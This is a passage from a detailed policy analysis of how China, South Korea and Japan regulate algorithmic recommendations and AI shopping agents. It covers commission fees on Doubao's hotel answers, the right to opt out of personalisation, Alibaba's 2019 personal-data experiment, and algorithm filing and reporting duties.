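The 2024 guidelines cover the use of algorithms to alter rankings and steer people to a purchase, but only where the result would also "constitute an advertisement", which in Chinese law means direct or indirect commercial promotion of goods or services. 郭, cited earlier on headphone recommendations, reads the guidelines as covering any such use of algorithms, even without that condition, and argues that chat assistants weaken this control.

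The shopping link gives regulators a better argument for treating Doubao's answers as advertisements. Its hotel answers led 林 to an order page on Douyin, and ByteDance earns money when the user books. The influencer in Hebi had also recommended a business, attached a link and received a commission, and officials treated the video as an advertisement. ByteDance could reply that the brand had ordered that video, whereas no hotel ordered Doubao's answers. It could add that every marketplace charges commission, and that this does not turn an unpaid search result into an advertisement.

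The reply is partly convincing, but it suits a list better than a single recommendation. A shopper who sees forty hotels can ignore the marketplace's preferences, but one who asks for a hotel and gets one name has handed over the choice, much as the influencer's followers had. SAMR could settle this in its promised guides by treating a recommendation with a purchase link and a sales-based fee as indirect promotion. That would also cover thousands of ordinary affiliate links, so SAMR may hesitate.

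An outside agent creates a different gap, because the buyer sees the marketplace's "advertisement" label only if the agent passes it on. If the agent buys the top product on a correctly labelled page, the seller's payment has led to the sale, but the agent's operator has neither taken money from the seller nor published an advertisement.

### How a sales fee can change a recommendation

Hotels now pay a commission of about 12% on bookings from Doubao, made up of an 11.4% service fee and 0.6% for payment handling, according to 中国基金报's *推荐酒店抽取12%佣金* (2026). These bookings previously counted as ordinary Douyin traffic, at a platform rate of 8%, so the commission on a 400-yuan room has risen from 32 yuan to 48. 吴 confirmed with Douyin's merchant service that charging began on 20 August 2026, and reports fees of 8% to 18% in categories such as education, leisure and fitness. Hotels can apply to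 leave the Doubao channel, according to 钛媒体's *豆包公关负责人回应* (2026).

Suppose a user asks an assistant that charges the same fee to find a room near a railway station. Three hotels fit. Hotel A has left the channel and takes bookings only through its own app. Hotels B and C pay the 11.4% service fee. The booking chances are invented, and the payment charge is left out because it covers a cost.

| Hotel | Price of room | Chance that the user books if the assistant recommends it | Service fee from a booking | Average fee per recommendation |
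|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 yuan | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 400 yuan | 9% | 45.60 yuan | 4.10 yuan |
| C | 500 yuan | 8% | 57.00 yuan | 4.56 yuan |

An assistant that considers only what the user is likely to want recommends A, while one that maximises fee income recommends C. No hotel paid for its position, and B and C pay the same percentage, but C comes first because its room costs more.

A sensible company would not maximise fees alone, because users who get poor advice leave. Suppose it values the goodwill from each booking at 100 yuan, on top of any fee. Hotel A is then worth 10% of 100 yuan, or 10.00. Hotel B is worth 9% of 145.60, or 13.10, and Hotel C 8% of 157, or 12.56, so the assistant now recommends B. Hotel A ranks first again only if the company values that goodwill at more than about 410 yuan, which is more than the price of the room.

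This could happen without anyone deciding to favour hotels that pay. Hotel A's guests book elsewhere, so if engineers train the assistant on orders completed in their own system, the data would include none from Hotel A, and the assistant would gradually rank it lower. ByteDance's statement that merchants cannot pay to influence the ranking would still be true.

There is no evidence that Doubao's fee has had this effect, and one test suggests otherwise. 吴's reporter visited three Beijing hotels that Doubao's answer had placed highly, and staff at all three said their hotel had no partnership with Doubao. But three hotels is a very small sample, and front-desk staff may not know what their head office has signed. The test also took place on the first day of charging, before the fee could have influenced any training data.

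A sales fee also has an advantage over paid ranking, because a company that earns only from completed sales has to recommend something the user will buy. An advertiser who pays per click pays even when the click doesn't lead to a purchase, so a shop can profit from an irrelevant advertisement. In the example, the fee would not have been enough to get a hotel with a 2% chance of a booking recommended. The fee distorts recommendations most among nearly equal products, where it harms each shopper little and is hard to notice, but can shift a great deal of business between sellers.

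The labelling rule may push companies towards sales commissions. A marketplace that sells positions has to label them, and shoppers click less on clearly labelled advertisements. A company that earns the same money through commissions avoids the label.

### Three proposed remedies

郭 proposes that chat assistants disclose whether commercial relationships affected a recommendation, name the sources behind the answer, and explain how they rank products.

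Disclosing commercial ties is the cheapest of these and the easiest to check. The company knows which hotels pay, and 中国基金报 reports that merchants' settlement statements now mark Doubao orders separately. The notice should give the amount, for example "we earn 45.60 yuan if you book this room". A vague line such as "we may receive a commission" would soon appear under every recommendation. Even a precise notice has limited value when the assistant names only one hotel. The user in the hotel example would learn that B pays a fee, but not that A suited them slightly better and paid nothing. Showing the best match that pays no fee alongside the one that does would help more.

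Naming sources would reveal when an assistant relies heavily on its owner's other platforms, which no payment rule covers. Duan Linfeng of the data company QuestMobile said in June 2026 that Doubao cited content from Douyin in 97.7% of its answers to questions about destinations and travel guides, as 吴 reports. ByteDance owns both. A user who saw the list of sources could look elsewhere. But the list would not show which posts a brand had sponsored unless the assistant also carried over the disclosures that the June 2026 review rules require. Sellers could also use the list to decide where to plant favourable text.

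Explaining the ranking is the weakest of the three if the company only has to describe its method in general terms, though it sounds the most thorough. "Location, price, reviews and fees" would truthfully describe every assistant in the example that considers fees, including the one that recommends B and the one that recommends C. Japan's duty to disclose whether money affects the order is better because it requires a definite answer that a regulator can test.

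An auditor could do that by asking the assistant the same few hundred questions before and after a hotel leaves Doubao's channel, and counting how often it recommends the hotel. A sharp fall would suggest that the fee matters but would not prove it, because leaving may also remove a booking link, and users may reasonably prefer hotels they can book at once. The auditor could allow for this by also testing hotels that stay in the channel but lose the link for a few days.

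China already has a rule that would supply some of the records. Article 15 of the Internet Advertising Measures requires anyone who publishes advertisements by algorithmic recommendation to keep the relevant rules and placement records in an advertising archive. Advertisers and agencies must hold such archives for at least three years. ByteDance would have to keep these records for Doubao's hotel answers only if regulators classed the answers as advertisements, so the classification would affect record-keeping as well as labeling.

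## The right to switch off personalised recommendations

Unlike a label, which only informs shoppers, an opt-out changes the recommendation itself, because the service has to stop using its information about the shopper. Chinese shoppers have the right to opt out under three overlapping laws. Korea has a narrower right over automated decisions, and Japan has no general equivalent.

### What Chinese law requires

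Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions, as Toner and colleagues translate it, contains four duties:

- The provider must give users either "a choice to not target their individual characteristics" or a convenient switch that turns the recommendations off.
- When a user turns the recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately.
- Users must be able to choose or delete the tags behind personal recommendations. A tag is a label such as "runner" or "new parent" that the software attaches to an account.
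- If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear any legal liability.

The company decides which of the two options in the first duty to offer. A shop could replace its personalised home page with a list of bestsellers or show no recommendations at all. Both comply, though most shoppers would find the bestsellers more useful.

An earlier draft of the Provisions also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped those words, which makes the right to delete tags more important. Shanghai's market regulator does advise against such tags in its 2021 trial guidance for marketplaces, *上海市网络交易平台网络营销活动算法应用指引（试行）*, and asks platforms to correct profiles they find to be wrong.

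Two older laws contain similar opt-outs. They cover different services and carry larger fines.

| Law | What it covers | What the shopper can choose | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Law, Article 18 (in force 2019) | Search results for goods and services that reflect a shopper's interests or habits | Results that ignore personal traits | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 in serious cases |
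| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 (in force 2021) | Information and marketing that software pushes to individuals | A version that ignores personal traits, or an easy way to refuse | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct a breach; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover in serious cases |
| 2022 Provisions, Article 17 | Every algorithm that Article 2 covers | A version that ignores personal traits, or an off switch; also which tags to keep | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, where no other law sets a penalty |

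The E-Commerce Law requires a shop that personalises its search results to offer impersonal ones as well, and the shop can't comply by removing search. Article 24 of the privacy law also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision that software made alone. It also bars unreasonable differences in price.

None of the three laws defines in any detail what makes an opt-out "convenient" or easy. The Shanghai guidance is more specific: marketplaces should not obstruct an opt-out, charge for it or let it expire after a set time. The guidance applies only in Shanghai, but regulators elsewhere could reasonably use the same test.

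### Korea and Japan

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act took effect in March 2024. It lets a person refuse a decision that a fully automated system makes by processing personal data, if the decision significantly affects that person's rights or duties. The person can also ask for an explanation. Unless the company has a justified reason not to, it must set the decision aside, have a human reconsider it or explain it. The right to refuse does not apply if the company made the decision with the person's consent, under a specific law, or to carry out a contract.

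A Korean shopper probably can't use Article 37-2 to turn off personalised rankings, because showing trainers above sandals on a home page doesn't change the shopper's rights or duties. A purchase creates a duty to pay, so the article fits an agent that buys things better than it fits a recommender. But the user of such an agent has usually signed up for it and told it to buy, so the exceptions for consent and contracts would often remove the right to refuse its decisions, though not the right to an explanation.

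Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information gives people no general right to refuse profiling or automated decisions. Article 35 lets them ask a company to stop using their data in certain cases, such as when the company obtained the data improperly, no longer needs it, or is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. Someone who just prefers a home page that isn't personalised would struggle to meet any of these conditions. The Transparency Act makes the largest online malls disclose what shopping data they collect, but whether shoppers can switch off its use depends largely on the settings each company chooses to offer.

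### Switches that are hard to find

Chinese apps had switches in place when the 2022 Provisions took effect. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, looked for them and published the results the next day, which CSIS carries in English as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* (2022). Xiong needed a fair amount of time to find the setting in several major apps, despite knowing it existed.

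Xiong then turned off personal recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The main feed shrank to at most three new items a day, old answers kept reappearing, and the same item sometimes appeared twice on the first page. The feed included nothing from the site's list of its most popular posts, which would have been an obvious replacement. Xiong suspected that the company was deliberately making the impersonal version poor so that users would turn personalisation back on. Zhihu may equally have put little effort into a feature it expected few people to use. Article 17 sets no minimum quality for the impersonal version, so a regulator would find it hard to act in either case.

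Some companies publish directions to the switch. Amap, a map app that also recommends hotels and restaurants, tells users in its statement on its algorithms to open "My", then "Settings", then "About Amap", then "Privacy settings". Few people would look for a recommendation setting under "About". Amap says users who can't find the button can contact customer service.

There seems to be no public figure for how many people use these switches. A trial registration by Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, describes a planned Peking University study of what persuades people to use one. The team planned to recruit 1,200 users of the short-video app and split them into three equal groups. One group would first read that turning off the algorithm can help prevent overuse, another that it can widen the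 range of information they see, and the third something irrelevant. Participants would upload screenshots to prove their settings, and the researchers would track whether people later turned the algorithm back on.

The registration contains no results. Its calculations assume the largest possible spread for a yes-or-no outcome, as researchers usually do when they have no good estimate of the true rate. With 400 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more. It would probably miss the effect of a message that persuaded one extra user in twenty, which on Douyin would be millions of people.

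### What happened when Alibaba removed personal data

The best evidence on what is lost when customers opt out predates the Provisions. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Alibaba removed personal data from the home-page recommendations of a random group of customers on an ordinary day in summer 2019. Three of the five authors worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that personal data is valuable, but the random assignment makes the basic comparison hard to dispute.

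The experiment covered 555,800 customers. For the control group, the algorithm used data about products, sellers and each customer, including past browsing and purchases. For the treatment group, it used only the product and seller data, and in practice recommended popular products. The home-page feed carried no paid listings, so advertising did not affect the comparison.

*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, a follow-up paper by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that customers in the control group clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw, against 1.1% in the treatment group. CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun teaches, puts the fall in the click rate at 75.3% and in the value of sales at 81.1%. Customers in the treatment group also looked at about a third fewer products.

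These falls apply only to the home-page feed, and many customers used the search bar instead. Yuan and colleagues found that extra sales through search offset 52.8% of the lost sales value. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the overall loss. If the average control-group customer spent 100 yuan through the feed, the average treatment-group customer spent about 19 yuan there and about 43 yuan more through search. The 43 yuan was a 6.4% increase, so control-group spending through search must have been around 670 yuan. Spending through the two together therefore fell from about 770 to 731 yuan, or roughly 5%. This is a large loss for a company of Alibaba's size, but much smaller than the 81% fall in the feed alone.

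Search recovered more than half of the lost sales but only 7% of the lost clicks. This suggests that many of the lost clicks were casual browsing, and that people who already knew what they wanted searched for it. The unrecovered sales probably include purchases that the feed prompted. Sales data can't show whether shoppers were worse off without those purchases.

Alibaba still influenced what people wanted after it removed personal data from its feed. The impersonal feed showed over 320% more groceries and furniture and 91% fewer clothes. Customers also browsed 26% more groceries and furniture in their search results, so the new mix seems to have given some of them new ideas. They browsed 9% more clothes through search too, apparently to find items the feed no longer showed.

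The impersonal feed favoured products that were already popular. CKGSB reports that products in the feed fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and that the top 1,000 took 90% of the places. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their home-page sales value, against 79% for leading sellers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from Sun's former university, USC Marshall, reports that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% fall. The figures support the narrower conclusion that sellers of every size lost home-page sales and small ones lost a larger share.

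According to USC Marshall, newer customers, women and people in smaller cities and towns reduced their browsing and buying most. CKGSB also includes people with low purchasing power in this group. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they knew how to search.

The experiment does not directly measure the effect of an off switch. Alibaba stopped using the data for customers who had not asked it to, and people who opt out may value personal recommendations less. The test also lasted only one day, and a company that had to run an impersonal feed for years might build a better one than a list of bestsellers.

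A later paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), models how much viewing Netflix gains from personalisation. It uses ordinary viewing data instead of turning personalisation off for a random group, so it has to assume that chance decides which titles a viewer sees once the model has accounted for the viewer, the title and the situation. That is a weaker basis for an estimate than Alibaba's random split, and viewing time is a poor guide to purchases.

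### What "off" could mean for an agent

An agent can work from its user's request, much as the search bar works from the words the customer typed. Switching off its use of other information about the user should therefore do less damage than in the Alibaba experiment, at least when the request is precise.

If a user writes, "Buy me running shoes, size 42, under 300 yuan," the agent may use four kinds of information, and switching off personalisation would mean something different for each.

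| Information | Example | What "off" could mean | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the request | Size 42, under 300 yuan | The agent ignores the details | The service, because the agent can't find suitable shoes |
| Needed for the order | Address and payment details | The agent deletes them after the purchase | A few minutes each time, to enter them again |
| Remembered | The user returned a narrow pair in March | The agent ignores earlier chats and orders | A warning that the next pair may not fit |
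| Inferred | Late-night orders suggest an impulsive buyer | The agent makes no guesses about the person | Very little here, but more if the request is vague |

A sensible reading of Article 17 is that an agent does not "target" users by following their instructions, even when those instructions include a shoe size, which is a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense.

The privacy law offers some support for treating the kinds of information differently. Article 16 bars a company from refusing service because a person withholds or withdraws consent to the use of data, unless the service needs that data. An agent's operator could therefore require a shoe size and an address, but would find it harder to require two years of purchase history.

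Article 17 lets an operator offer either an impersonal version or an off switch, so a company could provide one button that shuts down the whole agent and argue that it had complied. This button would add almost nothing, because people who don't want an agent can already avoid using one. Regulators could fix this by requiring agents to offer an impersonal version. The E-Commerce Law arguably requires this already when a platform-owned agent answers a request with a list of goods, since such a list is hard to distinguish from search results.

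Even with an impersonal version, it would be hard to separate what the user has stated from what the agent remembers. If a user told the agent in March never to buy leather, that instruction is both. An off switch that erased it could lead the agent to buy leather. It would be better to let users keep the instructions they gave on purpose and switch off the record that the software compiled about them. The right to "choose" tags as well as delete them fits this approach.

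Inference is harder to separate, because an agent can't understand language without it. A request for "a present for my father's 70th birthday" requires guesses about what a 70-year-old might like. An opt-out should allow these guesses but stop those about the user that come from outside the request. An auditor could test this by sending the same words from two accounts with very different histories. If the recommendations differ by more than the agent's normal random variation, the agent is still using personal data. This test would miss any guesses the agent makes about the user's age or income from their spelling and style. To detect those, the auditor would have to send the same request in several styles.

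An impersonal agent could also ask more questions, such as whether the user has wide feet, instead of looking up the March return. This takes longer, but the user decides what to reveal, and the agent can delete the answer afterwards. Questions would also reduce the concentration seen in the Alibaba experiment. If an agent recommends the same product to everyone who asks for running shoes, that product could get nearly all the sales. People who can describe what they need would probably do best in this mode, as experienced customers did when Alibaba's feed became less useful.

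Article 17's right to delete tags works reasonably well when a service keeps a list of interests that users can edit. An agent built on a language model may instead keep notes in ordinary sentences, such as "has a daughter who wears size 28", along with the conversations they came from. The right should cover these notes because they serve the same purpose as tags. But if the agent deletes a note and keeps the conversation, it can write the same note again, much as a recommender can recreate a deleted tag from stored clicks. The article mentions only tags, so users who want the underlying records removed would have to rely on the privacy law, which requires deletion when a person withdraws consent.

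### When an agent does the browsing

A shopper may have switched off personalised recommendations at a marketplace before sending an agent there. Whether the setting still has any effect depends on how the agent connects.

A marketplace that owns the shopping agent also controls the switch. Article 17 does not explicitly require one switch to cover every algorithm. Amap's statement describes the switch under its algorithm for pushed recommendations and lists its search algorithm separately, although search also uses past behaviour. A marketplace could likewise have one setting for its home page and another for its agent. A regulator who wanted a single switch could cite the article's requirement to stop "related services", but the phrase is vague.

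An outside agent that logs in to the shopper's account sees the pages that the marketplace prepares for that account, so the marketplace's personalisation switch affects the agent's choice. With personalisation off, the agent might see bestselling running shoes instead of the brands the shopper usually buys. It may then re-rank them using its own memory of the shopper, which the marketplace's switch doesn't control. A shopper may also turn off the agent's memory while the marketplace still personalises its results, so the agent chooses from a list already tailored to the shopper. To get a choice that isn't personalised, the shopper would have to change both settings, and no rule requires the agent's operator to mention the marketplace's setting.

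If the agent searches through an official connection without identifying the shopper, the marketplace has no personal history to use, so its switch for personalised recommendations has no effect. The agent could still send personal data by adding "usually buys premium brands" to the query, so the agent's own setting is the one that matters.

An agent's browsing can also affect the marketplace's profile of the shopper. If a user asks an agent to compare prams as a present for a colleague, the agent might open forty product pages while logged in as the user. Unless the marketplace recognises the agent, it may tag the user as expecting a baby and fill the home page with nappies. In China the user could delete the tag, but only after noticing it, and the agent's operator has no clear duty to report which pages the agent opened.

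## Filing algorithms and reporting to regulators

Labels and opt-outs help only the shoppers who notice and use them. Filing and reporting rules make officials responsible for spotting problems and acting on them. Companies must describe their software to a regulator, which can demand details no shopper would see. China requires the description when a service starts, and Japan requires a yearly report from its largest platforms. Korea asks for information mainly when it investigates.

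### How a Chinese filing works

Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions limits filing to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", as Toner and colleagues translate it. The Provisions do not define either phrase. Both clearly fit a microblog where millions argue about the news, but they fit a shop less well. Alibaba nevertheless appeared in the first batch of public filings, which suggests that large retailers do not rely on the wording to exempt them.

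The procedure runs on deadlines:

- Within 10 working days of launching the service, the company files its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a report assessing the algorithm, and the text it proposes to make public.
- The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to reply. If the file is complete, it must accept it, issue a number and publish the entry. If something is missing, it refuses and explains why.
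- The company displays the number in a clear position on its website or app, with a link to the entry.
- If any of the filed information changes, the company has 10 working days to update it. If the service closes, it has 20 to cancel the filing.

A service can run for up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, before its public filing entry appears. Officials check whether the filing is complete, but Article 25 gives them no power to reject a complete filing on the grounds that the algorithm treats shoppers badly.

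Article 27 requires the same companies to carry out a security assessment under separate state rules. Article 28 lets regulators run their own assessments and inspections. Any company under the Provisions must keep network records for these reviews and provide technical and data support, and officials must keep the trade secrets they learn confidential. A company that files false material loses its filing and receives a warning, and in serious cases faces the same small fine as for breaking the label or opt-out rules.

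### What the public entries reveal

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a microblog, describes a formula that adds a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could almost have guessed this. A seller whose kettles had dropped from the first page of a marketplace to the ninth would learn nothing useful from an entry like that.

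Sheehan and Du read the manual that the CAC gives to companies and found that companies file much more in private than the public sees. They must name each dataset used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload the self-assessment, which is never made public. But the study found no sign that regulators receive the code itself. It also cites a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

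The study describes the registry's first months, and later entries may be fuller, but its point about the purpose of the filings is more lasting. Companies assess "security", which the manual doesn't define and which may largely mean control over what people can publish. A company could assess this thoroughly without mentioning that it earns more from some products than from others.

Sheehan and Du still saw value in the registry, because before it officials had not known enough to ask good questions. Officials can learn which algorithms matter and what to demand next even from a thin description.

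### The separate filing for generative AI

An assistant such as Doubao also falls under China's rules on generative AI, which have their own filing system. A company that offers its own model to the public files with the national CAC. If its app instead calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers with the local CAC office. In both cases, the product must show which model it uses and the filing or registration number.

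By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Two months earlier the totals were 1,112 and 731, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of generative AI services, with no separate count for shopping, and exclude recommendation algorithms, which have their own registry.

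Scholars disagree about how demanding this system is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. The two routes may explain part of the difference, since an app built on a filed model has less to prove. This matters to agent operators because a company can launch a recommender and file afterwards, but if generative AI filing works as a licence, a new model has to wait for officials to approve it.

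### The push for algorithm data

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry and eight other agencies published a retail policy that would give regulators something closer to evidence. *事关电商、外卖“内卷”！9部门发文推动平台开放必要算法数据* (周, 2026) quotes it as saying that the agencies will promote platforms' opening of "necessary" algorithm data to regulators "according to law". The aim is to make recommendations and the distribution of traffic fair and transparent. The policy also tells platforms to rank on a range of measures and not to use price as the only core one.

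周 links this to years of price wars. Some livestreaming marketplaces gave the most exposure to the cheapest goods, which drove out better products and led to many returns. 中国网 reports that one stated goal of the policy is fair competition between online and offline retail.

*China pushes e-commerce platforms to share algorithm data with regulators* (Li, 2026) describes the policy as "requiring" platforms to share data, which is stronger than the Chinese wording. Trivium China's *Regulators move to level the field between online and offline retail* (2026) calls the document policy guidelines. Guidelines can't create penalties in China, so a platform that refused to share data could be penalized only if it broke another law. A commerce ministry official based the fairness goal on the competition statutes in an explanation published by 第一财经. Article 28 of the 2022 Provisions contains the closest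 existing duty to hand over data, and the market regulator SAMR, one of the nine agencies that signed the policy, can use it. The CAC, which holds the filings, did not sign the policy.

A stronger legal basis may follow. On 4 July, SAMR and the commerce ministry began consulting on amendments to the E-Commerce Law. The draft calls for more regulatory tools and more support for routine oversight, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft amendment to e-commerce law* (2026).

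A filing records a company's claims, and data would let regulators check them. Suppose a marketplace's filing lists price, quality and service as its ranking factors. Officials obtain the records of 10,000 searches for kettles and find that the cheapest kettle came first in 9,500. The marketplace seems to rank on price alone, though the cheapest kettle might also sell best and have good reviews. Officials could test this by looking only at searches where the cheapest kettle had poor reviews. If it still came first, the filing would be misleading.

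The data policy covers "platform operators", so it would apply to Qwen when it shops on Taobao but probably not to an outside agent. The draft amendment could cover outside agents too, since it also aims to clarify the duties of other participants in the platform economy. In either case, the rule on price would need care, because a user who asks an agent for the cheapest kettle wants a ranking on price alone, and a sensible regulator would treat that as the user's choice.

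### Japan's yearly reports and Korea's requests

Platforms send METI yearly reports under the Transparency Act. A panel of outside experts examines the reports and questions the companies. METI also runs a consultation desk for sellers. It publishes a draft evaluation for comment and then a final version, which the platforms must try to act on.

METI announced the results of its fourth evaluation of online malls on 17 December 2025, after a month of public comment (*Evaluation of Transparency and Fairness for Specified Digital Platforms Compiled*, 2025). The evaluation covered Amazon Japan, Rakuten and Yahoo! Shopping. METI said it would consider steps such as formal recommendations if the companies failed to improve.

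Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings on malls for a law firm in *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*. METI wanted the platforms to describe their measures in more detail and to widen their definition of a "complaint", so that they handle more of sellers' problems properly. It also asked them to check whether their search rankings run as designed, and to report the results in detail. This request goes beyond a Chinese filing, because the platform has to compare what its software did with what it was meant to do.

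No specific change can yet be credited to the December 2025 evaluation. The panel began examining the next reports on 29 June 2026, and its findings are planned for October and METI's draft assessments for November, according to MLex's *Japan starts annual review of Big Tech's fair dealings with business users* (2026).

The first round, which ended in December 2022, offers clearer examples. Shibata and Wakui (2023), in *Agile Platform Regulation*, report that one app store began accepting certain apps it had been rejecting, after realising during the discussions that its grounds for rejecting them might exist only in Japan. Platforms also became slower to suspend sellers' accounts. In METI's survey, 70% to 80% of sellers and app developers said that the platforms had become more transparent and supportive. The survey is weaker evidence than the changed app policy, because METI was asking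 about its own law and the answers record impressions.

MLex's *Japan's digital-transparency law to remain key for fair platform practices* reports that some critics call the law "toothless" and that a METI official defends it. The sanctions are weak, with a maximum fine of 1 million yen (about 7,000 euros in early 2023) for breaching the disclosure duty. Shibata and Wakui, both law professors, had expected the law to fail for this reason, but they came to think that other pressures had made up for the weak sanctions. Rakuten and Yahoo! Shopping were competing with Amazon for sellers, so a reputation for fairness was useful. Each platform also received about 100 questions from the ten-member panel. Foreign companies may have cooperated to show that Japan did not need a stricter law like the European Union's.

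That last incentive had limits. Neither Apple nor Google made substantial changes to its in-app payment policies in the first round, and lawmakers have since moved app stores to the stricter smartphone law. The malls remain under the gentler law, and its effect on them probably depends partly on the chance that lawmakers will move them to a stricter one too.

Shibata and Wakui also argue that platforms' explanations of their data and algorithms will never be enough. They propose that independent auditors check the algorithms and that experts hired by METI check the auditors' reports. METI has moved in that direction by requesting ranking checks, but the platforms still do the checks themselves.

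South Korea's E-Commerce Act has no equivalent of the Chinese filing or the Japanese report. Apart from the rules on reviews and foreign firms' representatives, the KFTC gets information mainly by ordering companies to hand over reports and other material. This approach spares most companies routine paperwork and produces documents about a specific problem, but the KFTC has to suspect a problem first. The KFTC also depends on what the company kept. The Act requires businesses to keep records of their transactions, which would show the headphones an agent bought but not the cheaper pair it passed over.

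### What a filing would describe in an agent

An agent's choice depends on a language model, the operator's standing instructions, the shops it can reach, its memory of the user, and the user's request. Many operators rent the model from another company, so they could not provide the list of training datasets called for in the CAC's manual. A Chinese filing would probably describe a shopping agent as software that generates text, filters searches and ranks products, a description that would fit most shopping agents.

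Article 24 requires an update when the filed information changes, which is a different test from whether the agent now buys different things.

| Change | Would the filed information change? | Would purchases change? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs a newer version of the model | Probably not, if the filing gives only the type of algorithm | Possibly, in ways the operator learns only by testing |
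| The operator adds "prefer shops that deliver tomorrow" to the standing instructions | Probably not | Yes, for many users |
| A user tells the agent never to buy leather | No | Yes, for that user |
| The operator lets the agent order medicines as well as clothes | Yes, because the field of application changes | Yes |
| The agent starts to pay without asking | Arguably, as a new form of service | Perhaps not, but the user no longer checks them |

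The CAC could ask for more detail, but then nearly every update would need a new filing. If an operator updated its agent every 10 working days and filing took as long as the rules allow, the entry for the first version would appear on working day 40, the day the fifth version went live.

The generative AI register suggests that companies are not filing at anything like that rate. In September and October 2026, 国家网信办 recorded a change to only one service's filed information, although more than 1,100 services were on the list when the period began. Companies surely updated more than one model in those two months. Some may have filed a new version as a new service, and the rest probably had entries too general to need changing.

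A change in the agent's behaviour would be a better trigger. The operator could run a fixed set of shopping requests before and after each update and notify the regulator if the results shifted by more than a set amount. It might measure how often the agent picks a product that earns the operator a commission. The set would have to be large to detect small changes. If that share is normally 30%, and the two runs are independent, 400 requests per run would reliably detect only changes of about nine percentage points or more. Detecting a change of three points takes about 3,700 requests per run, which is a lot for human testers but easy for software.

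The filing could then focus on features that change rarely and matter to users, such as who supplies the model, which shops the agent can reach, how the operator earns money and whether the agent can pay by itself. Operators can leave most of this out of the current form.

A yearly report like Japan's suits frequently updated agents better than an algorithm filing in one respect, because it covers past results. An operator could report what share of the year's purchases went to its own marketplace, however many versions of the agent it had used. But METI's request to check that rankings run "as designed" would be difficult to apply to LY's agent on Yahoo! Shopping, because a language model's choices don't follow a ranking formula that engineers can check them against. LY would first have to set targets for the agent, such as never exceeding the budget, and then count the failures.

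### Filing by sector and registering the agent

The Agent Opinions of May 2026 would make filing depend on what an agent is used for. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 11 provides for filing, testing and product recalls in "sensitive sectors and key industries", where regulators also decide which uses to permit. For lower-risk fields such as "daily entertainment and office work", it relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation.

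The Opinions do not put shopping in either group. The newsletter Geopolitechs places consumer uses in the low-risk group, which seems right for an agent that compares headphones. But the same agent might also order medicine or arrange instalment payments for a sofa. If regulators classify the whole agent by its riskiest use, most general assistants would need to file. Classifying each function separately would be more sensible, and an operator could then let its agent shop for headphones under self-assessment while waiting for approval to let it order medicine. Existing filing duties would presumably continue in the meantime, since the Opinions are a policy document.

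In Item 4, the agencies say they will "explore" a different idea, agent registration platforms. These would manage agents' digital identities, help other software find the agents, and hold declarations of what each agent can do. People could also use them to look up an agent's developer and any compliance certificates. Some technical groundwork exists. In July 2026 China published seven national standards for connecting agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin. They include standards for identity codes, identity management and descriptions of capabilities. The standards are guidance, so companies don't have to follow them.

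Filing is a poor way to connect an operator to what its agent did, and an identity code could help. Suppose a faulty agent orders the wrong size from 40 shops, about eight times from each. Without a code, each shop sees what look like mistakes by a few careless customers. If the agent presents a code with every order, a regulator can combine the shops' records and find about 320 mistakes by one agent. The code would not explain the mistakes, and an agent that clicks through a website like a person could avoid presenting one. A marketplace could also use the codes to decide which agents to turn away.

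### Costs, secrets and false reassurance

The 2022 Provisions set no minimum size for filing, so a five-person company can face the same forms as Alibaba. The generative AI system gives small companies an easier route if they build on a model someone else has filed, and many seem to take it. Local offices registered 224 apps in September and October 2026, up from 133 in the previous two months, while new filings rose only from 124 to 133. Training a model costs far more than filling in forms, so most of these companies would probably have rented one anyway, but the rules give them another reason to do so. A start-up that wants to compare prices across marketplaces may therefore rent its model from the owner of one of them. Japan avoids this burden by listing only very large platforms, but it knows little about the rest.

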